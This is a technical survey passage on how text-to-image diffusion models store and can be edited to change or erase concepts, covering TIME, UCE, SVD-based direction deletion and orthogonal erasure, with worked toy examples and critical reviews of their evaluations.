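If a layer works as an associative memory, it should be possible to change one stored pair without altering the others and see the change in every later picture. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried this on GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older kind of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass, with no prompt. Later researchers adapted the approach to Stable Diffusion by editing the matrices that read the prompt.

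### Hats on horses

Bau and colleagues treated a convolutional layer as a linear memory. In their example, the layer takes 512 features at each position and produces a 3 by 3 patch of 256 features, so its weights can be written as a matrix with 512 columns and 2,304 rows. Each stored input is the feature vector at one position, such as the top of a horse's head, and each stored output is a small patch of features that later layers turn into shapes.

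To change one rule, they looked for the matrix that returns a new output $v_*$ for the input $k_*$ and otherwise keeps the error on all the old pairs as small as possible. The solution adds a single outer product to the old matrix $W_0$:

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ sums $kk^{\top}$ over the inputs the layer normally receives. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of $k_*$ that many other inputs share, so the change depends mostly on what is unusual about horses' heads. Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers found $\Lambda$ by numerical search and took only the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ from the formula.

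In the demonstration, a user copied a rider's helmet from one generated image, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked a few more horses' heads to show where the rule should apply. After about eight seconds of computing, the generator produced new images of horses wearing hats, in many poses. In a generator of church scenes, another edit replaced domes with spires and changed 92% of the dome pixels across 10,000 images. Changing the same layer without the fixed direction reached 81% and disturbed the rest of the picture much more. Fine-tuning all the weights reached only 41%. A third edit, in a generator of kitchens, reversed a lighting rule, so that adding a window dimmed the reflections on the table.

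The narrowest edit worked best, as the memory model predicts, and this is hard to explain if the layer's weights have no such structure. The new outputs, however, came from the generator itself, which could already draw helmets, spires and trees. Bau and colleagues describe their method as connecting rules that the network already contained.

### Deriving the edit for cross-attention

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its method, TIME, changes the model's default for details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the colour of roses. It edits the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, whose outputs for a given prompt are the same at every denoising step.

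TIME takes two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The stored input is the vector $c$ of a word in the first prompt. The new stored output is the projection of the same word's vector $c^*$ from the second prompt, $v^*=W_0c^*$, where $W_0$ is whichever matrix is being edited and text vectors are columns. TIME discards the vector for "blue" because the vector for "roses" in the second prompt already encodes the colour.

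Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, extended the method to many edits at once and added a list of concepts to preserve. Their version is known as UCE. Both methods solve a least-squares problem for each matrix. With $E$ as the set of edited vectors and $P$ as the set of preserved ones, the problem is

$$\min_W\;\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

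The first sum penalizes deviation from the new outputs. The second penalizes changes to the outputs for preserved concepts, and the last term penalizes any change to the weights. TIME has no preserved set. UCE's published objective has no $\lambda$ term, but the method gets the same effect by adding every coordinate direction of the text space to the preserved set.

The objective is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

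$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)\,c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}(W-W_0)\,c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda(W-W_0)=0$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form edit:

$$W'=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+W_0R\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+R\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad R=\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. No training takes place. The computer multiplies and inverts matrices once, and the edit is done.

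The toy memory with two painters shows what the preserved set does. Its matrix returned $(1,0)$ for Van Gogh's input $k_1=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for Monet's input $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose an editor wants Van Gogh's name to retrieve Monet's output, so the new target for $k_1$ is $(0,1)$. With nothing preserved and $\lambda$ close to zero, the formula gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.75\\1&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'k_1=(0,1),\qquad W'k_2=(-0.6,\,1.6)$$

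The edit succeeds for Van Gogh but shifts Monet's output by $(-0.6,0.6)$. That shift is the correction made to Van Gogh's output, $(-1,1)$, multiplied by the overlap of 0.6 between the two inputs. Putting $k_2$ in the preserved set gives a different matrix:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'k_1=(0,1),\qquad W'k_2=(0,1)$$

The protected edit leaves Monet's output unchanged, but it changes the output for a third input, $(0,1)$, from $(-0.75,1.25)$ to $(0,0.5)$. The unprotected edit did not affect that output. Preserving one concept can therefore shift the damage to another that is not on the list of concepts to preserve.

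Since every target has the form $W_0c^*$, the old matrix can be factored out of the solution, as Novello and Tonello (2026) do in *Empty Space*:

$$W'=W_0A,\qquad A=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+R\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+R\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on text vectors and $\lambda$, so it is the same for keys and values and for every layer of the U-Net.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with two such matrices each, so an edit changes 32 matrices. Together they hold about 19 million weights, or 2.2% of the U-Net. Orgad and colleagues made an edit in around 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

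### What the first tests found

Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 pairs of prompts to test TIME, then removed 43 for which the unedited model could not reliably draw the desired result even when prompted for it. For each of the remaining 104 edits, they generated images from the edited prompt, five related prompts that should also change, and five prompts about similar subjects that should not. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green but a cat should not. They used CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to the old description or the new one.

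By this measure, TIME succeeded on 88.1% of images from the edited prompts, compared with 10.5% before editing. On related prompts it reached 69.0%, up from 12.3%. On prompts whose images should not have changed, the share of correct images fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Applying 82 edits at once lowered that share to 47%.

In a smaller experiment on eight edits, changing only the value matrices gave 59.8% on related prompts, and changing both keys and values gave 67.8%. Most of the effect came from the values, which fits the idea that values carry content while keys help to place it. However, eight edits are too few for a firm estimate.

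The method also shifted the model's social stereotypes. The share of its CEO images that showed women rose from 4% to 35.2% after editing. For other professions, the edit overshot the goal of 50%. The share of women in images of teachers, for example, fell from 84.8% to 35.2%. Editing one profession also changed the images of others, especially those with the same stereotype.

Gandikota and colleagues mostly tested deletion. To erase an artist, UCE maps the artist's name to the projection of a generic term such as "art". They also erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check whether the model still generated them. The classifier's average accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%. Its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, although the experiment didn't explicitly preserve any concepts.

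Gandikota and colleagues also took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. Up to about 100 erasures, images for ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before, with a CLIP score (multiplied by 100) of 30.1, down from 31.3. The score fell to 21.1 at 500 erasures and 16.8 at 1,000. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. A simpler explanation is that a text vector in Stable Diffusion 1.x has only 768 numbers, so 1,000 artists' vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Sending hundreds of them to the same output must change the output for many other vectors too.

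### The 2026 re-test

In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested TIME and UCE more strictly, as baselines for studying whether language models can write better weight edits. They applied 24 randomly chosen edits from TIME's set of 104 to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each on four newly written scenes, such as "A bed inside a cozy cabin" for an edit that turns beds into bunk beds.

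They scored the images in two ways. The first was the old CLIP comparison between two descriptions. For the second, they asked a model that answers questions about images whether the subject was present and whether the whole image matched the target description. Gao and colleagues call two yes answers a joint success.

| Method | CLIP success | Subject present | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 55.1% | 72.1% | 28.0% |
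| UCE | 46.9% | 69.6% | 21.5% |
| TIME extended by hand | 81.2% | 64.0% | 27.7% |
| Edits written by GPT-6 Astra, first version | 80.6% | 68.8% | 37.7% |
| Edits written by GPT-6 Astra, revised | 86.8% | 60.8% | 28.0% |
| Unedited model given the target prompt | 79.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% |

CLIP gives higher figures because it only measures which of two descriptions fits the image better. A picture of a green meadow with no cat in it is closer to "a green cat" than to "a cat", so it counts as a success. In a follow-up on other edits, two people labeled images that CLIP had passed, and by their labels 18% to 20% of those images did not contain the subject.

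The third row shows how misleading this can be. The hand-made extension of TIME, which used CLIP to tune its edits, scored 26 points higher than TIME on CLIP and also beat the unedited model given the target prompt. But joint success did not improve, and the subject was missing more often. The same pattern appeared when GPT-6 Astra revised its edits after seeing their CLIP scores.

Most of TIME's drop from 55.1% to 28.0% comes from the difficulty of the test, since the unedited model manages only 40.4% when the prompt asks for the result outright. TIME reaches about 69% of the unedited model's score by both CLIP and joint success, while UCE reaches 59% by CLIP and 53% by joint success. The joint success figures may also be somewhat too low, because in a check on three other methods, the automatic judge missed subjects that a human rater could see in 9 to 13 of 44 images per method.

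TIME's edits do change what the edited phrase produces, but the change carries over to new contexts much less often than the original 69% suggested. On the exact prompt that it edited, TIME achieved 71.2% joint success, close to the 78.8% of the unedited model with the target prompt. On TIME's own related prompts, it achieved 38.1% against 57.1%. Comparisons between methods are now hard to trust if they rely on CLIP alone. UCE's results on erased objects are less vulnerable to this flaw, because they came from a classifier and the aim was to make the subject disappear.

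GPT-6 Astra's first versions came within three points of the target prompt while changing the same 32 matrices, so TIME's shortfall is not a limit of editing these matrices. All 24 of these programs kept the outputs unchanged for a chosen set of text vectors, which always included those of the empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance uses the empty prompt at every step, so changing its outputs affects every picture. However, the 10-point advantage over the hand-made extension came from an exploratory comparison, and Gao and colleagues could not trace it to any single part of the programs.

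### Interference between similar concepts

In the toy memory, editing Van Gogh also changed Monet, in proportion to the overlap of their inputs. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern in a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object. They trained the model to remove the style "Abstractionism". The closer another style's text vector was to that of "Abstractionism", the worse the model drew that style afterwards, and the more its keys and values changed.

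Lee and colleagues trace the interference to $W_K$ and $W_V$. A linear map can separate two vectors only in proportion to the distance between them:

$$\lVert Wc-Wc'\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

If two styles have almost the same text vector, their keys and values will also be close, unless the matrix greatly magnifies the small difference. Moving one style's output far away therefore also moves the outputs of styles with similar vectors.

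The damage accumulates when removal requests arrive one at a time. After 12 successive removals, the model no longer produced meaningful pictures. Removing all 12 concepts together did much less harm and left the weights far closer to their original values. Sequential removal moved the weights further even when both procedures had used 2,100 training steps, so the number of steps did not explain the difference.

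In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) measured interference from UCE in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When UCE erased a painter's style, the share of images in which an automatic detector found that style fell from 65.5% to 37.2%. Detection of neighbouring styles fell much further, from 63.6% to 14.0%. UCE did better with celebrities. Detection of the erased celebrity fell from 68.5% to 0.2%, while detection of the others fell from 62.1% to 47.4%. Styles may be harder to isolate because they have more in common with each other than faces do, though Moon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

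In Gao and colleagues' test, giving UCE a list of prompts to protect raised the share of unrelated images that stayed correct from 73.0% to 86.8%, while joint success on the edited subjects fell only slightly, from 21.5% to 20.8%. Choosing the list is still difficult, since protecting one concept can harm another. Several newer methods try to spare related concepts by choosing a better direction for the change to the weights.

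Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use the same kind of correction as Bau and colleagues, but apply it to attention values while the model is running and leave the weights alone. If $t$ is the value vector of the unwanted concept and the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, they remove the component of each value along

$$d=\Bigl(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t$$

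The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts share. Erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way changed images of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and dogs less than an earlier method that removed $t$ itself, and it lowered Snoopy's CLIP score slightly more. When Snoopy and Mickey were erased together, the other characters again changed less, but Mickey was erased less completely than under the earlier method. Mickey may be recognisable partly because of features he shares with the kept characters.

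TIME and UCE compute an edit from the text vectors of a few fixed phrases, and the edit does not reliably carry over to other wordings of the same idea. Moon and colleagues instead ran the model on a few prompts, recorded each cross-attention layer's output during denoising, and extracted the main directions for the unwanted concept and for the concepts to keep. A simple classifier using these directions recognised about five times as many new prompts for the concept as one using directions from the text vectors. Their weight edit reduced detection of the target styles to 20.7% and kept detection of neighbouring styles at 60.1%.

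Concepts may be harder to erase from larger models. Novello and Tonello count 340 million key and value weights in Stable Diffusion XL, nearly 18 times as many as in version 1.5. When UCE was used to erase Van Gogh from the larger model, CLIP still recognised his style in 86% of images, down from 100%. They suggest that information about the concept is spread so widely through the larger matrices that UCE's many small changes cannot remove it. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and repeats a simple update until 80% to 90% of the key and value weights are zero. With SPACE, recognition of Van Gogh's style fell to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's, which they wanted to keep, fell from 100% to 58%.

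The formula gives a reason to doubt their explanation. UCE's edit is equivalent to multiplying the text vectors by $A$, which does not depend on how many rows the matrices have. The new keys and values for the edited phrase therefore come just as close to their targets in a matrix with many rows as in one with few. The weaker result in the larger model more likely comes from other parts of the prompt, or from how later layers respond to the new vectors. Given the Picasso result, SPACE's stronger erasure may come as much from general damage as from precision.

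### Has the edit changed the knowledge or only the word?

All these results are compatible with the view that visual knowledge is distributed and that the edited matrices didn't hold it. On this view, the edit changes what "Van Gogh" maps to, and the later convolutions and self-attention layers still contain everything the network needs to paint like him.

For TIME and UCE, the algebra makes this objection precise. In each method, every one of the 32 new matrices equals the old one times the same matrix $A$. Multiplying the text vectors by $A$ before they enter the U-Net would therefore produce the same images without changing any of its weights, so the edited images cannot show that its key and value matrices stored the concept's appearance. Researchers who edit the text encoder intervene one step earlier.

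Other findings support the same conclusion. Orgad and colleagues say that TIME cannot teach a model new visual concepts, and they found that its success on an edit correlates at 0.73 with the unedited model's success when given the target prompt. Lee and colleagues found that, when training overwrites one concept with another, the weight changes depend mostly on the replacement. Mapping two different concepts to the same replacement produced very similar changes, which would be odd if each removal erased a separate store.

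Lee and colleagues also moved the weights gradually from their original to their edited values. For many concepts, the pictures looked the same over much of the range and then the concept abruptly disappeared, which resembles a switch more than a gradual loss of knowledge. Keys and values change smoothly with their matrices, so the abrupt change must arise in the nonlinear steps that follow.

Gandikota and colleagues compared their method with ESD-u, an erasure method that trains the whole U-Net except its cross-attention layers. ESD-u lowered accuracy on erased objects from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on other objects, to 63.2%. Editing the cross-attention matrices does less damage to other objects, but it is evidently not the only way to remove one.

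Defenders of the memory view can answer that rewriting an associative memory means replacing one link with another, and that some of a model's knowledge consists only of such links. The assumption that roses are red links a flower to a colour, and after TIME changes the colour to blue, a vase of roses also comes out blue, although nobody edited that phrase. When TIME balanced the sexes for "physician", the change spread to surgeons and neurologists, while "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. For this kind of knowledge, redirecting a word differs much less from changing an assumption than it does for brushwork. Even so, the link could be in the text vectors instead of the matrices, since changing either has the same effect.

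Redirecting a concept can also delete its old output from the layer. After the unprotected edit of the toy memory, the input $(1.67,-1.33)$ still retrieves Van Gogh's old output of $(1,0)$. After the protected edit, no input can retrieve it because the top row of the matrix is zero, and the layer gives the same output for both painters. In a real edit, $\lambda$ is above zero, so a small difference between the two concepts remains.

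The best reply is that these edits are equivalent to a change of words because of the targets chosen. TIME and UCE use only targets of the form $W_0c^*$, which the old matrix already produces for some text vector. That choice also explains why they cannot teach the model a new look, but the least-squares formula itself accepts any target. Moon and colleagues' edit multiplies each old matrix on the output side by an operator specific to that layer, so no single replacement for the text vectors would reproduce it throughout the U-Net. It also removed styles more completely than UCE while preserving neighbouring styles. This suggests that the layers' outputs contain usable structure beyond what the text vectors supply, although blocking those outputs would also deprive any later store of knowledge of its input. Neither TIME nor UCE attempted the harder test of writing in an output that no prompt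 could have produced and getting a coherent new style from it.

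## Changing concepts through directions in the weight matrices

TIME and UCE rewrite a matrix so that a chosen phrase produces a different output. Bae and colleagues instead split each output-value matrix into simple parts and weaken the ones that respond most to a concept. This requires no replacement concept, and counting those parts gives an estimate of how much of cross-attention the concept takes up.

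### Splitting a matrix into directions

The technique is singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, the same sum that showed earlier that any matrix can pass for a memory:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_ir_i^{\top},\qquad Wx=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(r_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each part measures how far the input $x$ points along the input direction $r_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$ (the singular value), and adds that much of the output direction $u_i$. All the directions have length one, and the input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions. In two dimensions, a matrix turns a circle of inputs with radius one into an ellipse. Its long axis points along $u_1$ and its short axis along $u_2$, with half-lengths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$.

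The toy memory of two painters, which returned $(1,0)$ for Van Gogh's input and $(0,1)$ for Monet's, splits into two parts. The last two columns give $\sigma_i(r_i\cdot x)$, the amount of each output direction that a painter's input produces.

| Strength | Input direction | Output direction | Van Gogh | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.79 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

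Adding the two output directions in equal amounts gives Van Gogh's output, and subtracting the first from the second gives Monet's. Both painters' outputs therefore depend on both directions. The first direction encodes the difference between the painters, and the second encodes what they share. If we delete the first, the memory returns the same output, $(0.5,0.5)$, for both names.

### From two prompts to a list of directions

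Bae and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 195 cross-attention heads in 16 layers. They decomposed each head's output-value matrix. A text vector in this model has 1,024 numbers, but each head reduces it to a value of 64 numbers, so only 64 directions per head have a strength above zero. On their project page, Bae and colleagues count 12,480 such directions in the whole model.

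To find the ones that matter for Van Gogh, they compared two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt into a single vector, $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ or $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$, and scored every direction by

$$s_i=\sigma_i\,\bigl(\bar c_{\text{concept}}\cdot r_i-\bar c_{\text{base}}\cdot r_i\bigr)$$

This score is the extra amount of $u_i$ that the head would produce for the second prompt. Taking the difference cancels most of what the prompts have in common, here the mountain. They then ranked the directions of all the heads in one list by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, and selected a top percentage of them as the set $S$. The edit to each head scales the selected directions and leaves the others alone:

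$$\widetilde W_{OV}=W_{OV}+(\alpha-1)\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i\,r_iu_i^{\top}$$

The text vectors are rows here, so $r_i$ comes first. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the selected directions, setting it to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and values above 1 strengthen the concept. Computing the full decomposition for four pairs of prompts took 33 seconds on one graphics card.

The score has two limitations. It averages the tokens with equal weight, whereas the softmax weights them differently at each image position. It also measures only how much a head's output changes, and a large change may matter little if later layers don't use that direction.

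### A strong direction need not be a relevant one

People often use SVD to compress data, keeping the directions with the largest singular values and dropping the rest. A reader who hears that a concept has "dominant" directions may therefore think of the largest singular values. But the score is a product of two numbers. Suppose one direction has a strength of 10 and the two prompts differ by 0.01 along it, while another has a strength of 2 and the prompts differ by 0.3. The contributions are

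$$10\times0.01=0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\times0.3=0.6$$

The weaker direction contributes six times as much as the stronger one to the difference between the outputs. In a head with only these two directions, it would account for 97% of the squared difference.

Bae and colleagues examined heads that scored high for all three of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. The directions with large contributions were spread across the whole range of singular values, and their pattern differed for each painter. This is probably because some of the strongest directions respond to nearly every prompt, so they barely distinguish one prompt from another.

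### What happens when the directions are gone

Scaling the 20 heads that responded most to "Van Gogh", about a tenth of the total, made the style weaker or stronger but also changed other features of the picture. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2025) also ranks whole heads by concept. Scaling the top 10% of directions from all the heads kept the change closer to the style.

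Deleting the top 15% to 20% of directions removed a concept from the generated images, but deleting more than 30% could damage images in general, so the margin for error is fairly narrow.

The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping only the selected directions and setting all the others to zero. With the directions for painters' styles, the model produced texture and colour without a scene. With those for neon light, it produced glowing outlines, and with those for nudity, it produced complete human figures with their surroundings. When the researchers deleted the nudity directions instead, the model produced clothed figures or empty scenes. The empty scenes suggest that these directions probably also carry part of what makes the model draw people.

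They deleted the top 20% of nudity directions from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated images from I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The share of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 25.03% to 4.24%, compared with 8.06% for UCE. SLD-Strong, which steers each denoising step away from unwanted content without changing any weights, reached 2.33%, so a low detection rate is little evidence of where the model stores a concept. Deleting the directions also reduced image quality more than UCE did. On 1,000 ordinary captions, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images (lower is better), was 40.67 after the deletion and 34.43 for UCE.

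The deletions were less complete in a later test. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, applied the method to 36 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, again deleting the top 20% of directions. A classifier based on CLIP still detected the style in 54.8% of images for the 12 artistic styles, and the object in 45.2% of images for the 12 kinds of object. For nudity, the deletion also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.54 to 30.64. The paper gives no detection rates for the unedited model, so the size of the drop is unknown. A CLIP classifier can also detect a style that a person would not notice. Still, these rates make it doubtful that deleting a fifth of the directions is enough in general.

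Bandara and colleagues also measured when the directions are active. At each of 30 denoising steps, they recorded the cross-attention output for a prompt with the concept and one without it, averaged the difference over the image, and projected it onto the output directions. Half of the total activity for objects fell within about the first 6 steps, and for styles within about the first 9. Objects also came before styles in Stable Diffusion XL. The number of active directions fell during generation. Since the weights stay fixed, this change must come from the image features and the attention they produce, which a score computed from text alone leaves out. Bandara and colleagues then deleted only the active directions, more strongly when the concept was more active. This lowered style detection to 41.2% and did less harm to other images.

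Two further checks by Bae and colleagues are partly circular. In the first, they plotted the outputs of heads for prompts with and without the concept. The two groups of points were separate before the deletion and overlapped after it. But they had chosen the deleted directions because those directions separated such prompts, so the deletion was bound to bring the groups closer. In the second check, they rebuilt the difference between the prompts from the selected directions in two heads and compared it with all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. For nudity, the closest tokens included "nude" and "naked". The rebuilt vector is part of the original difference, which came from prompts about nudity, so this mainly confirms that the selection captured the intended concept.

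A more useful check would delete the same number of directions at random, but their paper does not include one. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *From Weights to Concepts*, but on the image encoder of a CLIP model, using photographs of birds against unusual backgrounds that mislead the classifier. Deleting the directions they had matched to backgrounds raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 72.0%. In that network, at least, accuracy depended on which directions were deleted, not only on how many.

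### Directions for age and smile in a model without text

According to Bae and colleagues, the output-value matrix alone translates meaning into visual content. In *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025, revised 2026), Anand, Vali and colleagues found meaningful directions in diffusion models that have no prompt or cross-attention. These were separate models trained on photographs of faces, cats, cars and rooms.

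They took the query, key and value matrices of one self-attention layer, multiplied the transpose of each by the matrix itself, and added up the three products:

$$C=\sum_{W}W^{\top}W,\qquad W\in\{W_Q,\,W_K,\,W_V\}$$

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that $C$ stretches without turning. For a single matrix $W$, the eigenvectors of $W^{\top}W$ are the input directions of the SVD of $W$, and $W^{\top}W$ stretches each one by its squared singular value. The first eigenvector of the sum $C$ is the direction in which a small change to the image features most changes the queries, keys and values combined. To edit a picture, the researchers added a multiple of an eigenvector to the features entering the layer at fairly noisy stages of denoising, leaving the weights unchanged.

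In the face model, the leading eigenvectors changed broad attributes such as age and gender, and later ones changed smaller regions of the face. The team also edited expressions, such as smiles. The size of the change was proportional to the size of the push. In a test of 15 directions on 100 faces, the similarity between the original and edited faces, measured with a face-recognition network, averaged 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best of four earlier methods. In the models of cats, cars and rooms, the main directions changed pose and shape.

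The mathematical argument for choosing these eigenvectors is weaker than the pictures. It relies on the assumptions that the image features are uncorrelated with equal variance, which is roughly plausible while the latent is mostly noise, and that the attention weights $S$ satisfy $S^{\top}S\approx I$. Because attention weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the second assumption holds exactly only if each position attends to a single, different position, but ordinary attention mixes many positions. The value-matrix term also changes from $W_VW_V^{\top}$ at the end of the derivation to $W_V^{\top}W_V$ in the definition of $C$, and these matrices generally have different eigenvectors.

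People also named the directions after seeing their effects. Age and gender are among the main ways portraits differ, so almost any large edit that still leaves a plausible face might seem to change one of them. The paper does not compare its eigenvectors with random directions of the same length.

Despite these doubts, a model can evidently learn to vary age or expression without any words, using only the layers that process the image. In a text-to-image model, the cross-attention layers might therefore only push the image features along directions that the other layers already use. The output-value matrix would then control whether a face looks "old" or "smiling", while the knowledge of wrinkles and raised cheeks would be stored elsewhere. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that patterns specific to a concept remain in self-attention after an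 edit to cross-attention.

This comparison is limited because a model trained without captions had to store everything it learned about faces in its image layers. A model trained with captions could distribute that knowledge differently, and Anand and colleagues leave cross-attention for future work.

### Shrinking the weights and turning them

In *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the size or the direction of weights matters more. They trained a small autoencoder on pictures of flowers, then replaced the products its filters compute with either the lengths of the vectors alone or the angles between them alone. The angles were enough to restore the flowers almost perfectly, but the lengths gave nothing useful. The lengths' failure is hardly surprising, since they don't show whether a filter matches a patch of the image.

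Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, tried something similar on the key and value matrices of a text-to-image model, comparing how three changes affected pictures of a cat. Multiplying all the weights by 0.5 had almost no effect. Applying the same small rotation to every weight vector within each layer clearly changed what the picture showed. Rotating every weight vector separately ruined the image. They concluded that the direction of the weights carries the meaning, that their size matters little, and that image quality depends on the angles between them.

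Halving a matrix halves every $\sigma_i$ in its SVD and leaves all the directions unchanged. A shared rotation keeps every $\sigma_i$ and every $r_i$ but turns every $u_i$. By the usual measure of distance between matrices, a rotation would have to turn every output by about 29 degrees to change the weights as much as halving them does. A small rotation therefore changes the weights less than halving does, yet it has a larger effect.

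This result is compatible with Bae and colleagues' edit, even though that edit changes only strengths. Halving all the strengths shortens a matrix's output without turning it, whereas deleting selected directions turns it. In the toy memory, deleting the first direction moved Van Gogh's output from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, a turn of 45 degrees. Both experiments fit the idea that later layers respond mainly to the direction of their input.

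However, the rotation test does not show that the matrix stores the concept "cat". Rotating back recovers the original output exactly, so the rotation only puts what the key and value matrices produced for "cat" into a form that the rest of the network did not learn to use. A layer that only passed on a signal from the text encoder would fail in the same way. The evidence is also limited to example pictures for one word.

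Sun and colleagues turned the observation into an erasure method. It starts from nearly the same least-squares problem as UCE but allows only rotations and reflections. If the columns of $A$ are the current outputs for the concepts to erase and to keep, and the columns of $B$ are the desired outputs, the problem is

$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\lVert PA-B\rVert^2$$

Because the lengths of $PA$ and $B$ are fixed, minimizing the distance between them is the same as maximizing their total overlap. Taking the SVD of $BA^{\top}$ and setting all its singular values to 1 gives the best $P$, and the new weights are $PW$. The final method replaces the exact target for an erased concept with the looser goal of pushing the concept's outputs away from directions that a chosen substitute does not use.

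They tested this by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, CLIP recognised the erased object in 2.7% of images, down from 98.6% before the edit. It still recognised the other nine in 98.6%. After erasure with UCE, CLIP recognised the erased object in 13.5% of images.

For these erasures they edited only the key matrices, which affect only how much attention each word gets. The objects disappeared even though the output-value matrices, where Bae and colleagues locate the concept, were unchanged. Bae and colleagues could still be right, because a stored association has no effect if the layer no longer gives weight to the word that retrieves it. But researchers can remove the same kind of concept by changing either half of the attention formula, so a successful removal doesn't show which half stored it.

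### Separate entries or a shared code

Bae and colleagues took the top 10% of directions for each concept and measured the overlap between pairs of concepts, dividing the number of directions they share by the number that appear in either set. Most pairs shared few directions, but Van Gogh and Monet shared more. Bae and colleagues conclude that the model builds each concept from its own combination of shared components. On this view, the matrices represent Van Gogh in a distributed code rather than as a separate entry.

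The toy memory shows why shared directions are weak evidence for that view. We built it from two separate entries, one per painter, yet both of its singular directions are involved in retrieving both painters. SVD returns perpendicular directions, so it cannot return two stored inputs that overlap. Painters with similar text vectors will share directions whether the model learned them as separate associations or as combinations of common parts.

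The low overlap between other concepts is equally weak evidence that each concept has its own entry. The ranking assigns every concept the same number of directions, however simple or complex the concept. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the directions, would share about 5% of their combined members, so we would expect low overlap from unrelated lists.

Gentile and colleagues described each singular direction in the last layers of their CLIP model as a mixture of a few phrases. One direction matched several shades and examples of red, another matched winter clothing and bare trees, and a third matched things that come in twos. If directions in cross-attention are similar to these, it would take many of them to represent a painter's style. The number may also depend on the concept. *Concept Acupuncturist (2026)* divides cross-attention activity into learned features instead of singular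 directions, and finds that suppressing one feature removes nudity, but that suppressing any single feature does not fully remove "church".

The spread of contributions across heads also supports a distributed code. Bandara and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the five most important of 128 heads accounted for 23.0% of the total contribution for concepts such as nudity and violence, 22.3% for objects and 18.0% for styles. That is about five times an even share, but the other 123 heads still account for around four fifths of each concept's total contribution.

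In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a fifth of all directions is still 2,496, or an average of 13 of the 64 in each head. Their input sides all lie in a text space of 1,024 dimensions, so together the selected directions could cover that entire space. In Stable Diffusion XL, Bae and colleagues report that removing a concept requires 20% to 30% of the 83,200 directions, or between 16,640 and 24,960. A ranking will also look concentrated even if the scores are random. If they were drawn from a bell curve, the top fifth would hold about 65% of the sum of squares.

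## Restoring one layer at a time in a damaged model

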